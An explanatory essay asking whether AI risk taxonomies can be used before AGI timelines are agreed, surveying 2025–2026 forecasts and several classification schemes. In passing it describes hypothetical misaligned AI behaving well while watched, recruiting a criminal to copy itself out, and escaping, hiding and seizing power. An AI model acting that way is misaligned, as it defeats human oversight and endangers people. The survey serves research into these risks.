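# Whether AGI timelines must be settled before AI risks can usefully be categorised

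## The question, and what it would mean to settle AGI timelines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep such systems from doing serious harm, disagree by years or decades about when it will arrive. They also build risk taxonomies, which sort the harms AI could cause by a stated principle, such as their cause. They dispute how far these taxonomies depend on AGI timelines. Some researchers hold that people can accept and use a taxonomy while still disagreeing about when AGI will arrive. Others reply that assumptions about timing determine which risks get attention, so a taxonomy without them gives little guidance.

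Suppose one safety researcher, Ruth, expects AGI by 2030 and another, Colin, expects it after 2045. A colleague gives them both the same list of three risk categories: misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with AI. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Systemic risk is harm that arises from interactions among many people, firms and AI systems, with no single party at fault.

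Ruth and Colin can agree on a good deal without settling when AGI will arrive. They can ask whether each heading on the list names a harm that AI could really cause, whether two headings overlap, and whether something is missing. Colin may think that dangerous misalignment is twenty years off and still want it on the list. Someone who thought AGI impossible would strike out the entries that presuppose it, but that person disagrees with Ruth and Colin about whether AGI is possible, rather than about its timeline.

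It is harder to say whether the list is useful, because that depends on the user. A government office designing a form for reporting AI incidents needs headings that its staff can tell apart, and Ruth and Colin could fill in the same form. A foundation with ten million dollars to give away needs more than distinct headings. If Ruth believes the money must have its effect before 2030, a list that doesn't separate dangers of the next three years from dangers of the next thirty leaves her with most of the work of choosing what to fund.

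The next step is prioritisation, deciding which risks get money, people and attention first, and here the two may well differ. Much of the disagreement about timelines and taxonomies comes from confusing these questions. Someone who calls a list fine often means that its entries are correct, while someone who calls it useless without dates often means that it doesn't rank them, so both can be right about the same list.

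### Where dates enter risk management

Risk managers in other fields routinely keep these questions apart. ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. In identification, an organisation finds and describes what could go wrong. In analysis, it works out how likely each event is and how bad the consequences would be, given existing protections. In evaluation, it compares the results with its own criteria and decides which risks need action, and how urgently.

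A taxonomy is used mainly in risk identification. Dates are normally first needed in analysis, because a likelihood means nothing without a period. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has about a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a thirty-year mortgage, so a buyer given either figure needs to know the period it covers. Likewise, an estimate of the chance that AI systems take control from people needs a date by which this would happen. Dates are needed again in evaluation, because a manager has to compare the time a protection takes to build with the time left to build it.

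Categorising AI risks is not completely separate from estimating timelines. A team that looks for hazards over the next five years will look in different places from a team that looks over fifty, so the choice of time horizon can affect which hazards are listed before anyone has estimated a probability. Anyone who thinks the taxonomy and the timeline cannot be separated has to argue that this effect is large.

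### AGI, transformative AI and timelines

Writers set different thresholds for AGI, and for planning purposes some prefer the term "transformative AI", meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses this term in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay, and gives three examples: AI that could take over from humanity if misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord focuses on the arrival of transformative AI because most plans for making AI go well need to produce results before then, and events would probably disrupt any plan that matured later.

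In this debate, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level. People usually summarise it by the median, the year by which they think AI is as likely as not to have reached that level. An 80% interval runs from the tenth percentile to the ninetieth, so they think there is a one-in-five chance that the real date falls outside it. "Short" and "long" timelines are distributions, or scenarios, in which AI reaches the level early or late, and the words mean little until someone states the years.

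Which event a forecast dates matters as much as the year it gives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events that people may have in mind: the arrival of a system with particular capabilities, an effect in the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, AI running AI research without human involvement, a visible takeover, and human extinction. Two forecasters who agree completely can therefore name years far apart if one is dating the capabilities and the other the physical effect.

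Critics go further and conclude from this that terms such as AGI are too vague to forecast at all. Ord answers with an analogy to hikers who see a mountain rising through the clouds. As they climb, they meet a faint haze that thickens and later thins, and they can't identify the moment they enter or leave the cloud. Yet at some point they are plainly inside it, and later plainly above it. Expecting the cloud also helped them prepare, since they brought ropes for the stretch with poor visibility and cameras for the view from the top. A vague boundary is a much bigger problem for people at the boundary than for people planning ahead.

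Ord admits that this reply is limited because, by his account, frontier AI is already in the haze. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that current systems should count as AGI, and Ord, who sets the bar a bit higher, thinks this is debatable. That is one reason to forecast transformative AI instead, though his three examples of it are also vague and could arrive years apart. A more precise test has a different problem. If the milestone is AI that can replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, the date may depend on a few jobs that clients or courts reserve for people, which don't matter to a planner who wants to know when misalignment becomes dangerous. The vagueness is a reason to compare forecasts carefully, but it doesn't make them meaningless.

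### How far apart the forecasts are

The table gives five forecasts that Ord made or collected, each with its own definition. All predate the events of autumn 2026.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | AI smarter than almost all people at almost all things | Most likely 2026–2027 (said in January 2025) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050 |
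| Dwarkesh Patel, podcast host | AI that learns on the job as well as a person, in any white-collar work | Median 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI able to take over the world if it were misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

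Wider surveys show the same pattern. In 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast moved about 30% earlier between the two surveys, and its 80% intervals still ran from years to centuries.

Kokotajlo's and Ord's medians are eight years apart, and the two men have reputations on different sides of the debate, but their distributions mostly overlap. Ord's interval begins around 2029, so it includes Kokotajlo's median of 2030, and Ord's median of 2038 is well within Kokotajlo's interval. They overlap because each curve rises quickly to an early peak and then falls away in a long tail to the right, as one would expect for an event that cannot happen in the past but could be delayed for a very long time. Kokotajlo's curve peaks in 2028, yet he gives only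 a 27% chance of arrival by then and a 10% chance of arrival after 2050. When Ord overlays the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra for the same milestone, they look like one curve stretched by different amounts.

Part of the remaining gap may come from the definitions. Ord's milestone is harder to reach than Kokotajlo's, since a system can match the best experts some time before it doubles the pace of science. Correcting for that would bring the two medians closer together.

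Ord thinks that in much of the public disagreement, people are describing different parts of the same distribution. Those who worry about AI talk about the next few years because arrival then would matter so much, while more cautious people point out that ten to twenty years is likelier than two or three. Both are right on Ord's own curve. A single predicted year also leaves out information that planners need. Kokotajlo's curve gives 28% to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. A government that prepared only for the next term, the likeliest one, would be preparing for an arrival date that Kokotajlo thinks is probably wrong.

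Ruth and Colin may therefore disagree less than they seem to. If 2030 is Ruth's median, she may still give a one in ten chance to AGI arriving after 2050, and Colin may give the same chance to it arriving before 2031. They would then disagree about how likely different futures are, though they both take those futures seriously. If Ruth is instead certain of her date, overlap won't reconcile them, and Ord would say that she is wrong to be certain.

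### The swings of 2025 and 2026

Within five years, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5. Forecasts have also lengthened at times.

Many AGI timelines lengthened in 2025, partly because models fell short of expectations on the time horizon reported by the evaluation group METR. This is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably good arguments for expecting horizons of eight hours by August of that year, but models did not reach that level. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically, so progress was faster than the old trend but slower than the most optimistic expectations. Forecasters update on the difference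 between what happened and what they expected, so their timelines could lengthen even in a year of fast progress.

Expectations reversed within months. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had just finished a piece on why timelines were lengthening when new coding agents won over tens of thousands of programmers in December 2025. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In July, Wiblin wrote in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* that his own timelines had shifted by about a year, which he thought was typical of people who follow the subject closely. He found fully automated AI research plausible in 2028, but saw a very real chance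 of slower progress into the mid-2030s. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates only slightly earlier.

By October, Todd (2026) had compared predictions with actual AI progress over the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that nearly all of them, including his own, had underestimated that progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. Company leaders were the main exception, and their predictions were only slightly too optimistic.

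The largest change followed on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff, who had spent months inside Anthropic, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

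A doubling may sound modest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why it moved forecasts so much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and read only the public version, without the redacted evidence. Her argument goes through three steps:

1. The overall capability of a model depends on training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. If each contributes equally and only the algorithms speed up, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.
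2. Researchers find better algorithms by combining their own labour with computing power for experiments. If the two inputs matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, and progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep the new pace for several months, the multiple has to rise further, to perhaps 10.

When asked informally, Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain from AI at about 12 times. If AI already multiplies research labour tenfold and better AI multiplies it again, naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain.

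Five days after the METR report, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its dates again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to the standard in Kokotajlo's forecast above. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave the researcher milestone a 50% chance before 2029. In November every author expected it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and their chances for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Under the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up of this size by November had less than a 4% chance.

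Others changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a somewhat less than 50% chance and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Patel, whose median in the table is 2032, now expects superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months on the present course. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the report as strong evidence for an earlier date for the full automation of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating by itself.

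There are good reasons to be cautious. At Anthropic's request, METR removed most of the evidence it had found most informative, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways even by those who saw it. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes one such interpretation. OpenAI's models showed a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning, and nobody credited that to coding agents. Anthropic may have had the same one-time gain a year later.

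In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that the tasks AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than benchmark trends imply. Extrapolated METR horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

If nostalgebraist is right, the case for runaway compounding weakens, but Anthropic's faster pace remains. Lifland and colleagues still reach a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 by extrapolating recent progress in a straight line, with no further acceleration. Naam's figures cast more doubt on the dates, because they suggest that progress on benchmarks may not carry over to the messy work companies need done. Someone who weighs this evidence fairly should expect AGI earlier than they did in the spring, but should still spread their probability over a wide range of years.

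### Why the uncertainty will probably not clear in time

Ord argues against waiting for forecasters to agree before ranking the risks, because the uncertainty is very unlikely to resolve until the events are upon us, and by then only crude, hurried responses will remain.

He expects the disagreement to last partly because the people who disagree are well informed and come from several fields, each with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person can judge. Anyone who holds a narrow range has to think it very unlikely that an equally capable colleague sees the matter more clearly, although this must be true about half the time. Many of the forecasters also hold wide distributions, so siding with one of them would not narrow the range much.

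The open technical questions support the same conclusion. Wiblin names four that divide people who expect superintelligence around 2028 from people who expect it in 15 to 25 years. The first is how broad a range of skills AI needs before it can improve itself without human help. The second is whether current methods will fail to teach some crucial ability, such as original insight or learning from few examples. The third is whether training on tasks with checkable answers, such as code, improves performance on tasks without them. The fourth is whether research will stall for lack of computing power even after AI has replaced the researchers. METR's November findings bear on the fourth question, but they cover only one company and are largely redacted.

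Better measurement would help, but measurement is not keeping up with the models' abilities. Wiblin notes that the best models had reached the top of METR's scale by July. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The November revisions are the best evidence against Ord because they show forecasters responding strongly to a single document. If the revisions were right and the dates have narrowed to the next year or two, the evidence would have arrived perhaps a year before AGI, too late to found a research field or negotiate most treaties. Ord predicted something close to this. If the revisions were wrong, they are another example of how unstable the forecasts are.

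Deep uncertainty about when AGI will arrive also doesn't entitle people to pick whichever date they like. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before, because the experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. This is a mistake because the mayor has to plan for both an eruption and a quiet year.

### Three meanings of "settled"

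In the strictest sense, settling AGI timelines would mean agreeing on the year AGI will arrive. That is too much to ask, since even a careful forecaster like Kokotajlo thinks AGI probably won't arrive in the year he considers most likely.

A more reasonable answer is that timelines are settled when everyone agrees on the probability of AGI arriving in each year. Ord suggests that a mixture of several experts' probability curves would serve an individual quite well. Requiring a group to agree on one curve before working together is still very strict, because its members would have to agree on all of it, including parts that don't affect anything they are about to do.

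The remaining answer is that a timeline is settled for a decision when people agree about it closely enough that any disagreement left would not change what they do. From here on, "settled" has this meaning.

Suppose a government can spend *C* now on an emergency team that would prevent a loss *L* if transformative AI arrives by early 2031, and would be worth nothing otherwise. If *p* is the probability of arrival by then, the team is worth having when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which means *p* must be greater than *C*/*L*. On Kokotajlo's curve of early 2026, *p* is a little over 50%, if his milestone stands in for transformative AI, while Ord's estimate is about 20%.

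If the team costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, both men should pay for it, and the timeline is settled for that decision even though their medians are eight years apart. It stays settled if Kokotajlo moves to 90% after the METR report. If the team costs a third of the loss, Kokotajlo should pay and Ord should refuse, so the timeline is unsettled for that decision and they have to keep arguing about dates.

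The calculation also assumes that both men accept the same *C* and *L*. People with identical distributions can still disagree about how bad a takeover would be or whether an emergency team could stop one, and more forecasting will not reduce that disagreement.

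## How AI risks are classified, and whether dates are built in

The value of the emergency team depended on a date, but a risk's category may not. A wrong date puts a risk in the wrong category only if the categories are based on dates. People who classify AI risks have sorted them by cause, by the kind of harm, by how advanced the AI has to be, and by when they expect the harm to come.

### Sorting by cause

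Ruth and Colin's list uses the three headings from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety. Grey and Segerie sort harms by who or what is mainly responsible: people, an AI system, or no single party. They chose this principle because it helps show where someone could intervene. For example, a company can refuse service to a malicious user, but that doesn't help when the system's own aims are the problem.

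Grey and Segerie rate severity on a separate scale, which runs from harm to particular people or places, through catastrophes that affect roughly a tenth of humanity, to losses from which humanity could never recover. So a forged invoice and an engineered pandemic can both count as misuse. They admit that the causes overlap, since someone who tampers with a model's training can make it misaligned, and competition can push firms to release systems too early.

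*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), by safety researchers at Google DeepMind, classifies risks for a narrower purpose. It groups them by the kind of protection they call for: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. "Structural" means much the same as "systemic". A mistake is harm that an AI system causes without knowing it will do so. In the paper's example, an AI agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a blackout. Testing and gradual release do a lot to prevent mistakes. They are less reliable against a system that knows its developers would object to the harm, because it may behave well while they are watching.

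Shah and colleagues say their four areas are not a categorisation, because they overlap and leave some risks out. If a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it copy itself off the company's computers, the case is both misuse and misalignment, and they would apply the protections for both. The boundary between mistakes and misalignment also depends on what the system knows. If the grid agent had known that the line would burn out and that its developers didn't want this, the same blackout would count as misalignment. Some kinds of accident may therefore move from mistakes to misalignment as AI systems come to understand more, whenever that happens.

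Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, divides causes more finely. Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions:

- whether anyone intends the harm
- whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful
- whether a human, an AI system or both together cause it
- whether one agent or several are involved
- whether the path to harm is direct or runs through feedback loops
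- whether the harm reaches outsiders
- whether it is a first effect or a knock-on effect

None of these is a date. Chin distinguishes "sudden" from "gradual" loss of control by how quickly people lose control once the process begins, and either process could begin in any year.

### Sorting by domain, and what "timing" means

The largest collection of AI risks comes from a team centred on MIT. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) extracted 1,612 risks from 65 existing taxonomies and reclassified them from scratch. By March 2026, the collection had grown to 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies (*The AI risk repository*, 2026).

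The domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. These divide into 24 subdomains, such as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation".

The same team also sorts each risk by its causes, using three variables called entity, intent and timing. Entity records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, and intent records whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal. Timing records whether the risk arises before or after end users have the AI product, not the calendar date. A coding error that leaves a model open to attack is pre-deployment, while criminals' use of the finished model is post-deployment. In the 2024 report, 13% of the risks were pre-deployment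 and 62% were post-deployment. The timing of the rest was unclear in the source documents or covered both stages.

An AI system that seized control from inside the company that built it, before any customer had used it, would therefore be a pre-deployment risk whether it happened in 2028 or 2048. Slattery and colleagues list as a limitation that their database does not record whether a risk is near-term or long-term. It also does not record how likely a risk is or how much damage it would do, so researchers who later asked experts to rank the entries had to collect these judgements separately.

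### Sorting by the stage of AI

Some schemes order risks without depending on dates. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sort catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and whose actions cause them. Narrow AI is good at particular tasks and can't improve itself. Young AI is somewhat more capable than most people, has begun to improve itself and must still fight for its survival. Mature AI has taken over the world. Turchin and Denkenberger put AI-assisted bioterrorism in the narrow stage, a system that kills people to gain world domination in the young stage, and a cold war between two AIs in the mature stage.

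They then attach dates to some of the stages. Drawing on a 2017 survey of AI researchers, they say "robotic brains" with some command of language could appear as early as 2024, and they give human-level AI a 50% chance by 2061. They put the mature stage at 2100. A reader who now thinks 2061 is decades too late can remove that date without moving any risk to a different row.

Turchin and Denkenberger expect AI's power to grow with time, so a risk's row in their scheme suggests how long people have to prepare a defence, and a wrong date makes that estimate wrong. A later AGI can also make a risk worse without moving it to another row. For example, they point out that computer viruses using narrow AI become more dangerous if superintelligence is delayed, because there will be more robots and connected machines to attack.

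A scheme of this kind assumes a particular sequence of events, though not particular dates. In the main scenario, an AI system improves itself, turns on its creators, escapes, hides and then takes power, though Turchin and Denkenberger allow that it might skip some steps. If people instead handed over power gradually and willingly, several rows would describe events that never took place, no matter when AGI arrived.

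### Sorting by date

Researchers have long divided AI risks into "near-term" and "long-term". Near-term risks usually include privacy, biased algorithms and accidents with self-driving cars, while long-term risks usually include AGI and superintelligence. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) compared published definitions and found that writers were mixing four distinctions, although the terms appear to sort risks only by date.

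Writers use "near-term" and "long-term" to classify AI risks in several ways. The terms can separate harms from today's AI from those that need something much more advanced, or effects society feels soon from those far in the future. Writers also use "near-term" for harms that are certain and well understood, and "long-term" for harms on an extreme scale. Even a single author can switch between these meanings. A 2017 guide to AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as the ones society is dealing with today, but long-term issues by capability, as the ones that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced.

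### Moving AGI from 2030 to 2050

Classifying three risks twice, first assuming AGI arrives in 2030 and then assuming it arrives in 2050, shows which of these schemes contain a date. The risks are that someone uses AI to design a dangerous pathogen, that AI systems take over, and that AGI causes mass unemployment. For the calendar division, anything expected within ten years counts as near-term.

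| Sorted by | Pathogen design | AI takeover | Mass unemployment from AGI | Entries that move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Misuse | Misalignment | Systemic risk | None |
| Protection needed | Misuse | Misalignment | Structural risk | None |
| Domain | Malicious actors and misuse | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Socioeconomic and environmental harms | None |
| Stage of AI | Narrow AI | Young AI | Young AI | None, though the dates beside the stages change |
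| Calendar | Near-term | Near-term, then long-term | Near-term, then long-term | Two |

Pathogen design remains a near-term risk even when risks are sorted by date, because it doesn't require AGI. The other two entries do, so their expected dates shift with AGI's. Ruth and Colin would fill in the first four rows identically and disagree about the last.

Even "long-term" depends on the date only when it means far off in time. It can also mean that a harm needs AI far beyond today's, or that its consequences would last. Takeover is long-term in both of these senses, whichever version of the test is used. This ambiguity matters more than it did in 2020, because some forecasters now expect fully automated AI research in 2027. Someone who calls takeover a long-term risk because its effects would be permanent can easily sound as if they are saying it is decades away.

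The test is limited because part of its result is true by definition. If misuse means harm that people cause on purpose, changing the date can't turn it into something else. The test shows that most headings contain no date, but it doesn't show how risks were chosen for the lists.

A recent Indian taxonomy shows how a date can enter at that point. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI safety risks in India's digital public services, starting with education and lending, into 37 classes and ties each class to a concrete event. It excludes risks that remain speculative in India's present deployments, such as a superintelligence that escapes human oversight and economy-wide job losses. It includes the risk of a model giving instructions for making harmful biological compounds.

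None of the headings includes a year, but the rule for inclusion refers to the present. An edition published in 2035 should list economy-wide job loss if AGI arrives in 2030 and destroys jobs on a large scale, but should leave it out if AGI doesn't arrive until 2050. The arrival date therefore determines whether the entry exists at all, which is a bigger effect than moving it to another heading.

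The rule makes sense for an auditor who has to check a lending system this year. It would be a bad rule for takeover, because anyone who waited to see one in a deployed system would add it to the list too late. Shah and colleagues likewise argue that nobody can wait to observe severe harms before deciding how to prevent them. They plan for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale and leave the new dangers of superintelligence for future work. They also think AGI by 2030 is plausible, but that belief affects which protections they study more than how they group the risks.

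### Assumptions besides the date

Other disagreements about what belongs on a list can look like disagreements about timelines, such as whether AI can ever get far beyond human ability. Shah and colleagues assume that it can. They found no principled reason why progress would stop at the level of the best humans, and they point out that AI has already passed that level in chess, Go and predicting protein structures. Someone who rejects the assumption would remove some entries permanently. Slattery and colleagues mostly avoid the question by recording each risk as it appears in its original source, without endorsing it.

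A misalignment category also depends on agency, because it makes sense only if AI systems can act on aims of their own. One expert who reviewed the MIT scheme objected to the word "actor", arguing that people use guns to kill but guns are not actors. The team changed the word to "entity", which covers both tools and agents.

The argument that capable agents would seize power usually rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all seek it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that challenges to the leading arguments for existential risk from AI bear on how to prioritise "immediate" and "distant" harms from AI, and on the case for spending on poverty or climate change instead. But a person can doubt that AI will seek power and still expect AGI soon. They might, for example, expect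 it in 2028 and think it will behave like a very good tool. Dividing harms into immediate and distant obscures this position, because it treats takeover as distant even for people who think AGI is two years away.

Authors also disagree about how severe a harm must be to be included. Chin counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause several million deaths or severely disrupt the world's social and political order. Grey and Segerie reserve the word for events that affect about 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people. Turchin and Denkenberger require human extinction or the end of civilisation. A pathogen that killed five million people would meet Chin's threshold but not Turchin and Denkenberger's, and it would meet Grey and Segerie's only if it also affected hundreds of millions of others. Turchin and Denkenberger also say they won't discuss technological unemployment,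 although their table gives it as an example.

Severity alone doesn't show how urgent a risk is, though Grey and Segerie write that sorting risks by scope and severity helps people see which ones need attention now and which need longer-term preparation. On Ruth's timeline, takeover is among the worst risks on the list and among the soonest, while on Colin's it is just as bad but there is more time to prepare.

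How finely a list divides risks can also affect how much attention each one gets. Suppose a foundation split 12 million dollars equally among the headings. Under Grey and Segerie's three causes, misalignment would get 4 million. Under the 24 MIT subdomains, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" would get half a million, and the three subdomains of discrimination and toxicity would get 1.5 million between them. Splitting the money this way would be a mistake, and a committee makes the same mistake with its time when it gives each heading ten minutes on its agenda.

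A detailed classification of AGI risks does not require a short timeline. Turchin and Denkenberger split the young stage into four steps, including an AI that has rebelled but is still confined and an AI that has escaped and is hiding, yet they worked from a survey that put the median date for human-level AI at 2061. Their interest in catastrophe explains the detail at least as well as any forecast does.

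People can also dispute which category a risk belongs in without mentioning dates. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, a forum post, put a small group's permanent rule over the world under "AI-enabled dystopia". A commenter proposed moving it to "long-term AI misuse", because such long-lasting authoritarian rule seems implausible without AI. "Long-term" here describes how long the regime lasts, regardless of when it begins.

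### The dispute over near-term and long-term risks

Many researchers also use the two labels for two camps. In *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, Seth Baum calls them presentists and futurists. Presentists want practical work on the AI that people can build now or soon. Futurists focus on advanced AI, either because they have an intellectual ambition to build it or because they have an ethical concern for effects far in the future. Baum thinks the two sides should cooperate where their interests overlap instead of arguing about which kind of AI deserves attention.

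The camps have often argued harshly. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared fear of advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there. Kate Crawford, who studies AI's social effects, called such fears a distraction from the real problems AI causes today. Some on the other side replied that present harms hardly matter compared with the dangers of advanced AI.

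*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sets out two of the main complaints. According to the distraction argument, attention to unlikely extreme risks takes money, talent and public concern away from harms that already fall mostly on marginalised people. The scoping argument is a complaint about AI ethics. It holds that ethics researchers criticise whole social systems, and that engineers often can't turn their recommendations into changes to a model.

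Timelines matter much more to the distraction argument. It depends on the extreme risks being improbable, which is harder to maintain if AGI is likely within a few years. A critic who expects AGI soon can still make the argument, either by doubting that AGI would seize power or by holding that society owes more to people whom AI is already harming. The scoping argument hardly depends on dates, since a recommendation that engineers can't carry out is as hard to carry out in 2030 as in 2050.

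Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, answered both camps by calling the division between them a mistake. They argued that people who care about the long term should follow present issues closely, because today's research directions, policies and partnerships could shape what happens later. People who work on present harms can in turn use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning.

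Prunkl and Whittlestone object that the labels make people argue about the wrong thing. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni attacked the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never said superintelligence was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and could achieve anything yet. A survey of arrival dates couldn't settle that, though it would be relevant to how soon the work had to start.

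Prunkl and Whittlestone also think the labels hide the long-term effects of AI that exists now. On a chart that plots how advanced the AI is against how far in the future its impacts fall, they place most of their own research among the later impacts of AI that exists now or may come fairly soon, because they believe the field has neglected these impacts. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* gives the example of biased algorithms, rising unemployment and power concentrated in technology companies, which together could lock in far more extreme global inequality than exists today. This harm wouldn't need AGI, and it could last beyond our lifetimes.

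The labels also fit the two camps' research badly. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the vocabulary of papers in AI ethics and AI safety. Bias, fairness, labour conditions and environmental effects are more typical of the ethics papers, while the safety papers discuss methods such as tracing the circuits inside a neural network, making a model forget what it has learned, and monitoring its written reasoning. Researchers can use all of these methods on current models, which means that much of the supposedly long-term camp's daily work concerns AI that already exists.

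Another approach is ordinary risk management, which puts every risk on one grid of likelihood against impact. A hospital plans both for this winter's staff shortages and for a pandemic that may not come for thirty years. This answers the claim that taking one kind of risk seriously means ignoring the other, though money and staff are still limited. The dispute about dates remains, because on a grid for the next ten years Ruth would rate takeover as more likely than Colin would.

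Some critics would refuse to fill in the grid because they regard the choice of which risks to discuss as political. When AI researchers and company leaders signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called it interference with regulation. These critics object to the influence that talk of extinction gives AI companies, so a better estimate of the probability of extinction wouldn't satisfy them.

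Prunkl and Whittlestone concede that people would still disagree about priorities if the near-term and long-term labels were dropped. Someone who expects very fast or sudden progress in the next few years has reason to treat preparation for advanced AI as much more urgent than someone who expects slow progress and time to solve today's problems first. They recommend stating that expectation openly, along with whether a project concerns current or advanced AI and immediate or long-term effects, so that a reader who disagrees can see which belief to challenge.

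## The argument that categories can be accepted before the date is agreed

Most headings in AI risk taxonomies contain no date, so people who disagree about when AGI will arrive may still be able to use the same taxonomy. The argument that they can has four premises:

1. The categories sort risks by cause, not by date.
2. People who disagree about the date can therefore agree on what belongs in each category.
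3. A classification is useful if it helps people find gaps, match risks to remedies, assign responsibility, collect evidence and understand one another.
4. People can do all of this without agreeing on a date.

The conclusion is that the classification is useful before timelines are settled.

No single author gives the whole argument, so this version is a reconstruction. Premise 1 comes from Grey and Segerie, who sort risks by what is mainly responsible for them. Slattery and colleagues state most of premise 3 when they explain what the MIT repository is for. Premises 2 and 4 have no such source. The nearest published claims are about agreeing on how bad a risk would be or which laws to pass, which isn't quite the same as agreeing on categories. Premise 1 needs a small correction, because MIT's domain taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of harm. The argument still works, since neither way of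 sorting uses dates.

The weak version of the conclusion is that the classification is useful for some purposes, such as recording incidents. On this version, timelines are already settled enough for those purposes, because the work is the same whether Ruth or Colin is right about the date. The strong version adds that the classification is enough to guide spending, so dividing a budget doesn't depend on who is right either.

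Slattery and colleagues mostly defend the weak version, but they recommend that companies use the taxonomies to "inform resource allocation decisions", which comes close to the strong version.

### What people with opposed timelines have agreed on

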